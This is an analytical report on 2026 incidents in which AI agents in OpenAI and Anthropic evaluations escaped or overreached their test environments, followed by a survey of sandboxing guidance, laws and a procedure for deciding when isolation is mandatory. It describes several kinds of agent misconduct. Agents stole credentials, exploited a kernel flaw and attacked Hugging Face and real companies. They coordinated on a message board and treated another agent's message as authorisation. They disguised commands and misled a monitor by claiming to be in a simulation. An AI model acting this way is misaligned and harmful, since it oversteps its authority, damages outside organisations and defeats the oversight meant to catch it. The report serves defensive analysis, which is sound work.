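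On 19 July at 12:03 UTC, a monitoring tool reported unusual activity by accounts linked to the package server. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. Over those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself. They also used a recently published flaw in the Linux kernel to take over a machine that hosted the package server. Stopping the runs sooner could have prevented at least some of this.

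On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to the intrusion, which connected the two investigations. OpenAI disclosed its involvement the next day.

### Impossible tasks and shared discoveries

No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. For any single task, the rate of discussion was therefore higher in the unsolved group by a factor of

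(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47.

This is strong evidence that agents looked for help when they were stuck. It does not prove that every unsolved task was impossible, but METR says the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had usually received tasks that could not be solved as intended. OpenAI also found that agents allowed more reasoning were more likely to use the message board.

Accounts differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. The company later reconstructed about 17,600 actions and concluded that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*). METR, which could read the agents' reasoning, thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of starting the message board, the agents had found a way to produce the flags without solving the tasks, but they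 believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained a flag. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

METR estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and sent over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so no more than about 6% used the board, and some agents that found it refused to help. The small share is not very reassuring, because one agent could post a password or a method for all the others to use, so one success made the next more likely.

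Agents also influenced one another's judgement. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because the attack was outside its task. Another then posted a message telling it to go ahead within six minutes, and the first agent treated the message as authorisation.

Training had probably made such behaviour more likely. OpenAI had trained the research model behind most of the attack during the weeks when the earlier message board and internet access were available. OpenAI's review of one training run found that the model probed its surroundings more often as training continued, and that successful probing sometimes earned a reward. A leak in a training environment can therefore expose data and may also teach the model to look for leaks elsewhere.

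OpenAI believes its production safeguards would have helped. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and software around its Codex product cut the model's tendency to attack infrastructure to less than 1% of the earlier level. OpenAI also says its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. But OpenAI had improved that monitoring using what it learned from the incident, so this is weak evidence that it would detect a different kind of attack.

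### Anthropic's open test environments

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents across six of them (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). In August, it found a fourth incident, from January. All four happened in evaluations built by Irregular, an outside company that helps Anthropic test its models.

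| Model | What it did | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has made only a preliminary assessment |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, copied user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real but continued |
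| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems | Concluded that it was still in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped once it concluded that the target was real |

None of these models escaped from a sandbox. The prompts said there was no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left a connection open, so the isolation was only nominal. In the three incidents disclosed in July, the models mostly got into the organisations' systems by basic means, such as weak passwords. Trying to reach an outside address before each test would have revealed the connection, and Anthropic acknowledges that neither company checked carefully enough.

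The incidents also went unnoticed for a long time. Two of the affected organisations had detected nothing when Anthropic contacted them. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained in a letter that the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for about three months, and that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught it. The January incident took even longer to find because Anthropic's first search had missed a set of records. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

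Anthropic at first described the three incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment (how well their behaviour matches what their developers intend). It later said it had relied too heavily on the models' statements that they were in a simulation. Its researchers re-ran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript and added clearer signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged a greater chance of harm but continued its attack until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness as well as to the open connection.

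Mythos 5's reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's new monitors. When Anthropic tested it on the transcript, the monitor concluded that no real harm was occurring because the model repeatedly claimed that everything was simulated. This result supports auto mode's practice of withholding the agent's explanations from its classifier. Even so, auto mode's classifiers would have blocked only two of the three main incidents.

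Anthropic still believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been offline as intended. AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access, and its runs support this view because harm depended on what the network allowed and how the model behaved.

### Engineering failure or a new standard of isolation?

Some security specialists see little new in these events. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* says the "durable takeaways are older than the headline", and recommends isolating whatever runs code, limiting privileges and using short-lived credentials. Much of the evidence supports this. If OpenAI's package server had kept its users apart, the agents could not have used it to leave each other messages. An offline package store would have closed the route out, though agents could then have used only the packages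 someone had added to it. An update would have fixed the kernel flaw that agents exploited on 19 July. The Anthropic incidents had a simpler cause, an open internet connection.

Others think capable agents have changed what counts as adequate isolation. One of the investigators, writing on Planned Obsolescence, calls the Hugging Face attack a "major warning shot". Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

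Events after the July outage best support this second reading. OpenAI's engineers removed the flaw they knew about, and within two days agents had found another way out. Willison (2026) notes that JFrog's release notes for the corrected version list eight vulnerabilities. When thousands of agents can examine a shared service for days and exchange what they find, its operator can no longer reasonably treat an undiscovered flaw as a remote risk, as is often possible when ordinary programs use the service.

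Both escapes used the same server. The second shows that fixing individual flaws was not enough, but agents might not have escaped if OpenAI had removed the server. Trail of Bits' virtual machine experiment is better evidence about sandboxes without such an obvious weakness.

The two readings agree about the mistakes but disagree about how much margin for error a designer has. OpenAI's choices were ordinary, and a less capable or less persistent model might never have exposed the mistakes. With these agents, a shared service became part of the boundary and needed the same scrutiny as the hypervisor. The incidents cannot show how often a coding agent would behave this way in ordinary work, because the models had instructions to attack something and ran without their usual safeguards.

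### What the companies changed

On 20 July, OpenAI required every workload in the affected research environment to run in a microVM, and at first blocked all outbound traffic. It later removed the package server from that environment. By 25 July, it had stopped all training and use of the research model responsible for most of the attack.

OpenAI's longer-term design has two independent layers of network control, one at the sandbox and one around the cluster of machines. High-risk workloads are not allowed to reach the internet, even indirectly through another service, although some can use a store of cached web content. That store is still a permitted path, and OpenAI says it is hardening or replacing such services.

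OpenAI also now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule addresses the failure of 27 June, when responders understood what was happening but let it continue. The company is still developing a way to stop evaluations automatically if nobody responds.

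Anthropic concedes that it had largely relied on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. It paused external cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and moved its own high-risk tests to stronger isolation. It now asks outside evaluators who test such models with reduced safeguards to follow several practices:

- Block internet access by default, allow a connection only to the model's own service, and verify this before every evaluation.
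- Have the model try to escape first, under close supervision and without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox.
- Confirm that each task has a solution.
- State what is out of scope as an instruction, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claiming that there is no access.
- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and end any run that goes out of scope.

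Checking that tasks were solvable would have helped at OpenAI, where unsolved tasks drew many agents to the message board. This check may be difficult to apply to the hardest tests, because the developers of a new challenge don't always know whether an attack is possible. OpenAI is also training its models to stop or ask for help when a task appears broken, which would cover cases the check misses. The permitted connection to the model's service also needs its own controls, since Claude Cowork leaked files through such a connection.

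### Outside scrutiny

OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate its key findings and help identify improvements. JFrog worked with OpenAI to reproduce the flaws and check the patches. Neither task was an independent test of the rebuilt sandboxes. OpenAI's own safety advisory group and a committee of its foundation's board reviewed the remedies.

METR's investigation is independent evidence about the agents' behaviour, but it did not cover OpenAI's remedies, the earlier incidents in training, or the agents' later takeover of OpenAI's own systems. Two METR employees and a Redwood Research researcher on contract to METR spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 full transcripts, far too many to read closely, so they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR says nothing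 important to its conclusions is missing, except where it notes otherwise. METR took no payment but used free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000 by its own estimate.

METR found that agents had successfully disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. But OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its scorers and monitors. Both could be right if the monitors use different records from the ones METR read, but settling the question would take an outside test.

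According to The Decoder, METR says that to find the root causes of such an incident, investigators need to run the models involved, see complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an initial eight-week investigation of Anthropic's four incidents, with access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic does not say that METR will test the company's new sandboxes.

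## What standards, vendors and laws require today

Government agencies and vendors now tell organisations to isolate AI agents, and sometimes word this advice as a requirement, but they set no penalties for ignoring it. Laws that carry penalties mostly set general duties on security and risk, and leave each company to decide whether those duties require a sandbox.

### How firmly the guidance is worded

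In May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint advice, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. They tell organisations that deploy agents to "apply isolation where possible". They specifically recommend sandboxes for testing an agent before production and as one way to limit its actions during a gradual rollout. Under this advice, an organisation could test its agent in a sandbox and then run it without one, provided it could explain why isolation was not possible.

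The agencies are stricter about tasks, saying that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive work and never grant them broad or unrestricted access. Using an agent to repair a live service goes against this advice, however well the operator isolates the agent. Anthropic's engineers describe that kind of access as routine, so current practice already departs from the agencies' advice.

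The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), one of the six, published its own interim advice on 20 August, after the summer's incidents. Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* says the advice is "always" to run agents within a "robust sandbox". Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* also reports that agents should always run in sandboxes, but Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* presents sandboxing as advice for higher-risk deployments.

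"Always" is probably the better reading, since most accounts agree on it, but the intended audience limits its scope. According to Turner, the NCSC wrote mainly for organisations building environments in which agents will have significant autonomy, so a developer who approves each step of a coding assistant's work is not the main reader.

| Source | Operative wording | Main audience | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
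| NVIDIA | "Mandatory" limits on network access and file writes; a separate kernel only "recommended" | Organisations that use coding agents | A company's advice, which readers may adapt to their risk tolerance |
| Six agencies, May 2026 | "Apply isolation where possible" | Government, critical infrastructure and industry | Joint government advice |
| NCSC, August 2026 | "Always" use a "robust sandbox" | Builders of environments for highly autonomous agents | Interim advice, which formal guidance will replace |

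In a statement on the incidents, the NCSC's chief technology officer said that developers and users "must" have strong safeguards, real-time oversight and response plans from the outset, but he did not mention isolation. Under the centre's earlier advice on agents, described in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, an agent is not ready for deployment if the organisation cannot understand, monitor or contain its actions. That advice drew on ETSI EN 304 223, an international standard, for practices such as least privilege.

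### Why NVIDIA only recommends a separate kernel

NVIDIA says organisations must block three things: network access to arbitrary sites, writes outside the project folder, and changes by the agent to configuration files anywhere, including inside the project. It chose these controls because they address the most serious attacks that injected text can achieve and together stop simple techniques that attackers already use. If the network is open, for instance, an attacker can take remote control of the machine without exploiting any flaw.

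NVIDIA recommends virtualisation as one of six controls but does not require it, even though it counts kernel flaws among the risks that remain once the mandatory controls are in place. This is probably because exploiting a kernel takes more skill than using an unblocked network connection. Overhead does not explain the choice, because NVIDIA considers the overhead of virtualisation modest compared with that of calls to the model.

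This order suits ordinary attacks better than it suits a model such as GPT 5.6-Cyber, which can find kernel flaws for itself.

NVIDIA also lists limits on reading files outside the project as recommended rather than mandatory, which is harder to defend. Under the mandatory controls alone, only the network rule would protect a developer's SSH keys, and NVIDIA warns that exposed secrets remain a risk even with network controls. Read limits should be mandatory on a machine that holds valuable keys.

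Even the mandatory controls let users approve new connections, and some writes outside the project, case by case. NVIDIA says tools should not save these approvals for later use. If a user once allowed a legitimate change to the shell's start-up file, a saved approval would let an injected instruction change the same file again.

Two kinds of limit have no such exception. Users cannot override a company-wide list of forbidden files and destinations, and the agent cannot change its own configuration, so a user who wants a different setting must edit the file by hand. These limits would still hold if a user approved a plainly dangerous command, as the large majority of testers did in Anthropic's study.

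### How strong the isolation should be

Marchand and colleagues cited the NCSC for the view that a hypervisor is the bare minimum, but they wrote before its August advice. According to Turner, that advice sets out a scale for compute isolation, from an agent running alongside other workloads with nothing between them to an agent on dedicated hardware. Organisations can use the scale to compare their options, but it sets no minimum, so they can't use it to decide whether a hardened container counts as "robust".

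For particularly high-risk work, the NCSC describes the most robust approach as an isolated, disconnected environment with the necessary tools and information downloaded beforehand. It also warns that agents may find and exploit weaknesses in the controls around them, so it asks for several layers of isolation and regular configuration checks.

Infosecurity Magazine reports that the NCSC also wants organisations to separate, where possible, the environment where the agent runs, the supporting infrastructure and the service that runs the model. To address a failure like OpenAI's in July, they would have to limit what agents can do to shared infrastructure as well as run it separately, because OpenAI's agents were meant to have access to the package server.

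The six agencies focus more on what an agent can damage than on kernels. They recommend putting high-risk agents in distinct domains and preventing agents from writing to logs. In one of their scenarios, a company gives an agent broad write access so that it can install software updates. A malicious insider asks it to apply a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes the record of network activity. Moving this agent into a virtual machine would not protect the logs if the agent could still write to them from there.

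### Four levels of network access

The NCSC's most concrete proposal is a four-level scale for network restrictions, described in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026). The examples in the table come from incidents and practices in 2026, not from the NCSC.

| Level | What the agent can reach | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The whole internet | AISI's July exercise, in which agents acted against real people and organisations |
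| 2 | An approved list of destinations | A coding agent that may contact only a package server |
| 3 | Only the AI model's own service | Anthropic's new rule for outside evaluators who test high-risk models |
| 4 | Nothing outside, because the model runs inside the sandbox | An openly available model on a disconnected computer |

The NCSC advises denying all connections by default and allowing only those the task requires. Where an allowlist is too coarse, it suggests a proxy that can interpret the service's requests and hold unusual ones for a person to approve.

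Heaton, whose consultancy sells reviews of companies' AI use, recommends the scale as a quick health check. But he overstates the protection at level 2 when he says it closes the route by which a read-only agent can leak data. Claude Cowork's leak went through an allowed address. That address was Anthropic's own service, so level 3 would have allowed the upload too.

An operator at level 2 or 3 therefore also needs a check on accounts, like the one Anthropic added to Cowork. Level 4 removes the path, but only for an organisation that can run a suitable model on its own machines. Customers generally cannot do this with Claude or OpenAI's flagship models, which they reach through a remote service.

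### Oversight, credentials and the power to stop

Both sets of government advice treat the sandbox as one control among several. The NCSC wants each agent to have its own identity, separate from any person's, with only the permissions its task needs and credentials that expire as soon as possible. In OpenAI's test environment, by contrast, many agents shared the same credentials for the package server. Separate accounts make it easier to tell which agent did something and to cut off only that agent.

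The six agencies recommend human approval before actions whose failure would have serious consequences, such as connecting to an outside network, resetting a system or deleting critical records. They say designers or operators, rather than the agent, should decide which actions need approval. They also say agents should not be able to change their own privileges. Cursor's agent broke the spirit of that rule in Forever's test.

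An operator must also be able to stop an agent at once. The NCSC says ending the agent's process may not be enough, so the operator should be able to cut its network access and its link to the model too. The attack on Hugging Face spread over a weekend. The NCSC suggests running early experiments in office hours, when more people are available to intervene, and extending them to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective.

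To protect outsiders, the NCSC encourages operators to make their agents' traffic easy to identify, for instance by using internet addresses that anyone can trace to the organisation. Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it when it published its first disclosure. But traceable addresses help only when traffic leaves by the route the operator intended, and in AISI's exercise some traffic went through an anonymity network.

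### What the products enforce

A default setting can affect more people than any guideline, because many users never change it. Anthropic and OpenAI have made different choices.

| Product | Is the sandbox on by default? | Who can leave it? | Can an administrator lock it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Yes, with no network access for commands | The user, by choosing a mode with full access | Yes |
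| Claude Code | No, the user turns it on | The user, or a command that gets approval to run outside | Yes, but the administrator must also close the default exceptions |
| Claude Cowork | Yes, a virtual machine for the code the agent executes | Nobody, for that code, though local connectors run outside | It is always on; administrators choose which connectors to allow |

If a user never turns on Claude Code's sandbox, the operating system does not enforce NVIDIA's mandatory controls. The user relies on approval prompts or auto mode's classifier, which NVIDIA would regard as additions to a sandbox rather than substitutes for one. Codex has stricter defaults, but a user who needs to install packages has a reason to loosen them in the first session.

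A "yes" in the table also may not mean that the sandbox covers all of an agent's tools. NVIDIA observes that many agent products, like Claude Code, sandbox only shell commands, so an administrator who locks the sandbox on should check which tools it covers.

### What companies require of themselves

The strictest requirements in force are probably those that AI laboratories and security companies impose on their own staff. OpenAI now requires microVMs in the research environment that its agents escaped from, and Anthropic asks outside evaluators who test high-risk models to block internet access by default. CrowdStrike's *Secure Agent Harness Execution* describes seven independent layers of control around the agents that the company uses for attack testing.

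CrowdStrike reports that none of these agents has escaped so far. That is encouraging, but CrowdStrike is assessing its own defences, and it sells security products. OpenAI also believed it had tested and validated its sandbox before July. A company can change this kind of internal policy at any time, and outsiders may not learn that staff failed to follow it until after an incident.

Companies other than the two with the best-documented failures have also had such incidents. TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* reports that Meta and Google have each disclosed an escape from a test environment. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity linked to its agents. One of its agents hacked an Australian government website in June, the month after Australia's cyber agency published the joint guidance.

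### What the laws reach

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, addresses isolation only through broader duties, which the EU is phasing in. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of robustness and cybersecurity. Article 55 requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and to protect the model and its physical infrastructure. Neither article prescribes a sandbox for an agent's code, but a regulator could argue that a provider who runs a dangerous model without isolation breaches these duties. The Act uses the term "regulatory sandboxes" for schemes in which companies develop and test AI systems under an authority's supervision, not for technical isolation.

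California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers of frontier models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from their internal use of the models, and to comply with it. The state can seek civil penalties if they do not. A developer that includes isolation in its framework therefore turns a voluntary policy into something closer to a legal duty, which gives cautious companies a reason to promise less. The law does not cover an ordinary business whose coding agent deletes a customer's records.

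According to TechRadar, UK AI minister Kanishka Narayan has said that the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is likely to include AI protections focused on reporting and disclosing incidents. A reporting duty applies after containment has failed, but it could still improve sandboxes, since companies dislike disclosing failures and others can learn from them. However, the NCSC's chief technology officer has warned that relying on detection after an incident will not be enough. Narayan also told AI companies not to release systems whose risks they cannot adequately control, though this is not yet a rule.

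By the time of TechRadar's report, the companies had not been punished for failing to contain their agents. The changes after July followed public incidents, though legal duties may have influenced the companies' behaviour.

### Who checks, and who is left out

No organisation described here routinely inspects the sandboxes that businesses use. The UK's AISI tests the most capable models, often before release, which gives operators some idea of what a sandbox has to withstand. Its access to these models depends on the cooperation of American companies and the US government. TechRadar reports that in September 2026 President Trump asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their latest models with UK testers until US laboratories had tested them. Narayan says the UK has since worked with the White House to keep its access.

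Private testing may fill part of the gap. Professional Security reports that CREST, a non-profit body that accredits security companies, has launched a standard for firms that test systems built on language models. An independent assessor can check whether a testing firm meets the standard. The accreditation covers the testing firm, so a business still has to commission a test of its own sandbox and act on the result.

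The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend regular outside reviews of systems with powerful privileges, and repeated tests of whether an agent can get around its safeguards. They also acknowledge that the relevant standards are immature and security tools for agents have gaps. An organisation that follows their advice may therefore struggle to prove it to an auditor.

Customers can use a contract to create an enforceable requirement. Heaton suggests asking suppliers which of the four network levels an agent runs at, whose identity it uses, what the supplier logs, and how to turn the agent off. If the contract records the answers, a supplier who later fails to adhere to them may be liable. A large bank can insist on such terms, but a firm with ten employees will usually have to accept the supplier's standard terms or choose another product.

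Individual developers have the least protection. No employer locks their settings, the NCSC did not write mainly for them, and laws aimed at the largest AI developers do not require individuals to isolate anything. They depend on the protections the vendor turns on by default, even though their laptops may hold credentials for software that many other people use.

Those other people, and organisations such as Hugging Face, can secure their own systems and report an attack, but none of the guidance gives them a way to require an operator to sandbox its agent.

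## Criteria for making a sandbox mandatory

Current rules mostly leave organisations to decide whether an agent needs a sandbox. Several public schemes offer guidance, but they use different criteria, and each omits something important.

### Published decision schemes

In August 2025, AISI released software for running agent tests safely, with a protocol for choosing how much isolation each test needs. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes three separate axes of isolation. Tooling covers which tools the model can use and whether it can execute code. Host covers how well the sandbox protects the machine, and network covers contact with outside systems, including the internet. The senior managers responsible for a test then agree with its technical leads on how much isolation to use, case by case.

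Separate axes are useful because a test may need a strong host boundary but some network access, and the people in charge have to decide on each. But none of the axes covers credentials or whether damage can be undone, and the protocol can't guarantee a good decision. Eleven months later, agents did not break out of AISI's virtual machines, but they acted against real people through internet access that AISI had deliberately opened.

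Anthropic's test is whether the typical user has the expertise to approve an exception. It doesn't account for whether users will still read approval prompts after seeing dozens of them, what secrets the agent can access, or who else uses the machine.

Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* advises that "Not every deployment needs maximum security", and contrasts a developer's laptop with a company that processes many customers' data. It rates the containment options, calling gVisor and virtual machines "excellent" if set up correctly, but gives no threshold at which an operator must move from one option to another.

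Agent Zone's *Agent Sandboxing*, an online guide, crosses trust in the agent's inputs with the blast radius.

| Trust in inputs | Low blast radius | High blast radius |
|---|---|---|
| High: internal and vetted | Process-level restrictions | Container with reduced privileges |
| Medium: known users | Container with network controls | Container with read-only files and a strict system-call filter |
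| Low: untrusted | gVisor | Firecracker microVM |

The guide's general rule, to choose the least isolation that makes the worst case acceptable, is sensible, but its table doesn't always follow it. The guide's example of a high blast radius is an agent that deploys software to production. If that agent's inputs are trusted, the table lists a container with reduced privileges, which doesn't limit how the agent uses its deployment key. The table's lightest option, process-level restrictions, doesn't amount to a sandbox because, according to the guide, it leaves files and network open.

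*Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, which Coder's chief executive used to score OpenAI's environment, includes a checklist of eight questions. It classes all model-generated code as untrusted and requires a microVM or something equally strong for untrusted code, so almost every coding agent would need isolation that strong. The checklist handles credentials and remote services better than the other schemes do, and it doesn't count human approval as part of a sandbox's strength. But neither the checklist nor Pan's three questions cover whether damage can be undone or how good the model is at escaping.

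### A procedure in seven questions

The procedure below is this report's synthesis of these schemes and the evidence on approval, escapes and permitted paths. "Mandatory" here means that an operator should not run the agent without a sandbox. Whether an employer, a contract or a law should enforce that is a separate decision.

The operator answers seven questions about the agent as it would run without a sandbox:

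1. Does untrusted content reach the agent? This includes web pages, packages, other people's code and messages from strangers.
2. What secrets can the agent read, and what can it change? This includes any account it can use.
3. Is there a way out? Published output and shared services count, as well as the network.
4. Can a competent person judge each action before it takes effect? The answer is no if the agent runs unattended or asks too often for anyone to read the requests.
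5. Can the damage be undone? A backup can restore a deleted file, but nothing can recall leaked data.
6. Do other people's programs or data share the machine?
7. How able is the model at escaping, and are its safeguards on?

An operator who is unsure should assume the riskier answer. The answers then lead to one of the results below.

| Answers | Is a sandbox mandatory? | Minimum strength |
|---|---|---|
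| Others share the machine | Yes, on this answer alone | Separate kernel |
| The model's safeguards are off, or its task is to attack something | Yes, on this answer alone | Dedicated machine |
| Untrusted content, secrets and a way out | Yes, in combination | Basic |
| Untrusted content, and write access to something nobody can restore | Yes, in combination | Basic |
| Nobody competent to judge each action in time, plus either secrets and a way out or write access to something nobody can restore | Yes, in combination | Basic |
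| None of these | No, but recommended | None |

A shared machine is enough on its own to require a sandbox, because one user can't accept a risk on behalf of the others. Switched-off safeguards also require one, because only the model's own behavior then prevents harm, and that was not enough in AISI's July exercise. Untrusted content, secrets and a way to send data out are Willison's three conditions for data theft. The next combination has write access instead of a way to send data out, because an attacker can destroy something without sending data anywhere. The last combination applies even without an attacker, since agents also do damage by misreading instructions.

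The minimum strengths are cumulative:

- **Basic** means that the operating system or something stronger limits both files and network for every program the agent starts. The agent can't read secrets that the task doesn't need, and it can contact only listed destinations. If the sandbox fails to start, the agent doesn't run.
- **Separate kernel** adds a userspace kernel, a microVM or a full virtual machine.
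- **Dedicated machine** adds a host with nothing else on it and no outside connection except, if necessary, to the model's own service. Someone monitors the agent live and can stop it.

A mandatory sandbox must also be on by default. Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* notes that most agent programs now include some form of sandbox, but that users often have to turn it on themselves.

The model's skill can raise the minimum level of isolation required. If a model escapes the planned configuration in a test, the operator needs the next level up. If it has found previously unknown flaws in isolation software, basic isolation isn't enough on a machine that holds valuable secrets. Skill alone doesn't make a sandbox mandatory, because a capable model with its safeguards on may be working where there is nothing to steal or break.

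If a task needs dangerous access and meets the criteria for a mandatory sandbox, the agent must also have narrow credentials, and any action that can't be undone must be confirmed outside the agent.

On laptops as most developers use them, most coding sessions involve untrusted content, secrets and a way to send data out, so the procedure gives nearly the same results as the baseline view. Someone who holds the proportionate view could object to this. But an operator can change the result by removing the secrets or cutting the outbound connection, and may find that easier than maintaining a sandbox.

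### Six cases

| Case | Deciding answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Code execution in a hosted chatbot | Others share the machine | Mandatory, separate kernel |
| Developer's laptop with a public repository | Untrusted content, secrets and a way out | Mandatory, basic |
| Desktop agent for non-technical users | The same, and the user can't judge commands | Mandatory, basic, and the user can't lift it |
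| Build-pipeline agent with deployment keys that reads public issues | Untrusted content, secrets, a way out and releases nobody can recall | Mandatory, basic, with the keys kept elsewhere |
| Cyber evaluation with safeguards off | Safeguards off and a task to attack | Mandatory, dedicated machine |
| Disposable machine with no credentials and nothing to reach | None | Recommended |

In a hosted chatbot, a customer's approval is irrelevant because the risk falls on other customers and the provider. Claude.ai's gVisor container meets the minimum. The taxonomy would require a microVM, but Anthropic cautions that virtual machines aren't automatically more secure than gVisor, and measurements by Andronchik and Lokhmakov support this.

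The sandbox is mandatory for the developer with a public repository, even though she is competent to judge commands, because Anthropic's paid testers were also professionals and approved most of the dangerous ones. Claude Code's default settings don't meet the minimum, so she would have to turn the sandbox on, block access to her keys and stop commands from running outside the sandbox.

The University of Cambridge's *Docker sandboxes for agentic AI* describes a stronger arrangement for laptops. The agent works in a microVM that contains the project but not the rest of the disk. It can build and run containers there without touching the host's Docker software, and when the user signs in to Claude, the session token stays on the host. The agent's changes to the project still appear on the host immediately, so Docker's *Workspace trust* advises developers to review them as they would a stranger's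 pull request, including any to hidden files and editor settings that can run code.

A desktop agent for office workers has similar access, but its users can't judge whether an exception to the sandbox is safe. This affects who should be allowed to turn off the sandbox more than how strong its kernel boundary must be. A process sandbox that users can't turn off would meet the minimum, though Anthropic chose a virtual machine. Connectors that run outside the sandbox need their own limits.

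The build-pipeline agent is the riskiest of the ordinary cases, because anyone on the internet can send it text and its mistakes reach every user of the software. *Your Agent Sandbox Is a Suggestion* (Crosley, 2026) recounts how an attacker opened a GitHub issue and got malware into the next release of Cline, a coding agent. According to Rubinlake's *Sandboxed Execution for Coding Agents*, GitHub now runs its own agentic workflows in microVMs that share only the repository's working files with the host.

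A microVM doesn't help if the deployment key is inside it. The job that reads public issues should have no deployment key, and a separate job should publish the release after a person approves it. The operator must also check whatever passes between the two jobs, since a shared folder or package cache could carry the attacker's changes into the job that holds the key.

A cyber evaluation needs a dedicated machine partly because the model may crash its host, as GPT 5.6-Cyber did when it attacked Firecracker. Isolating the network is just as important. Paubox's *AI Safety Institute discloses cases of models acting without authorization* reports that in AISI's July tests, models planted instructions where they expected other AI systems to find them, and that one left public notes on GitHub for another. If the exercise requires an internet, the evaluators should simulate one.

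Evaluators also have to decide who can stop such a test. Coder's chief executive, writing in TechRadar, uses US nuclear power as his model. Automatic controls at the reactor act first, an operator on site acts next, and a central regulator mainly audits both. This order suits an agent that can do serious damage before anyone reads an alert.

On the disposable machine, an agent might convert public data files that have copies elsewhere. The machine is already a form of containment, so the only benefit of adding a sandbox inside it would be rebuilding the machine less often. The program that controls the agent should run elsewhere and send commands to the machine, as AISI's Inspect does, so that the machine doesn't need a key for the model's service or a connection to it. If someone later adds a token, a shared folder or an internet connection, the operator has to answer the questions again.

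### Exceptions

People are more likely to switch off a sandbox if it blocks legitimate work and allows no exceptions. Rashidi describes a review of 290 public reports of misuse across 13 agent frameworks, which found that the frameworks routinely offered a choice between unrestricted file access and constant approval requests. Narrow exceptions are an alternative to both.

Whoever is responsible for the thing at risk should decide whether to allow an exception to the sandbox requirement. A developer can make an exception for her own files, but only her employer can make one for the company's keys. A customer on a shared server can't make one for the kernel boundary. AISI's practice of involving both a senior manager and a technical lead is a reasonable model for evaluations with safeguards off, because the manager answers for the consequences and the technical lead understands the mechanism.

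An exception should cover one resource for one task, expire when the task ends, and leave a record. If people keep requesting the same exception, the operator should change the policy and test the new version. The operator should allow no exceptions during a session for some actions, such as the writes to sensitive files that NVIDIA would always block.

The agent must not grant its own exceptions. Because it is trying to finish a task, almost any limit in its way can seem reasonable to lift, and an attacker's text can supply more reasons. In his SC Media column, Karliner argues that a model's conclusion that an action would help with its task cannot authorize the action. Another agent's consent cannot authorize it either, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

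Claude Code is a borderline case because, when the sandbox blocks a command, the agent can choose to ask the user for permission to run it outside the sandbox. An administrator can remove this option, and should wherever the sandbox is mandatory.

Permanent changes to a policy need review by a second person. Rashidi found that all the enforcement systems in the survey assume an honest policy author, and that none deals with mistakes in the policy. Software can catch some of these mistakes. For example, the open-source project Apache Magpie has a tool that checks whether a policy still contains its required rules. For Codex, it requires the sandbox to be on, network access to be disabled, and a person to approve actions on request.

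### Testing whether the sandbox contains

Only an attempted violation shows whether a sandbox blocks what its policy file prohibits. AI Engineer's *Sandboxes and execution isolation* recommends pairing every claim about a sandbox with evidence. A claim that no direct traffic can leave needs a record of a blocked connection, and a claim about memory limits needs a test that tries to exhaust the memory.

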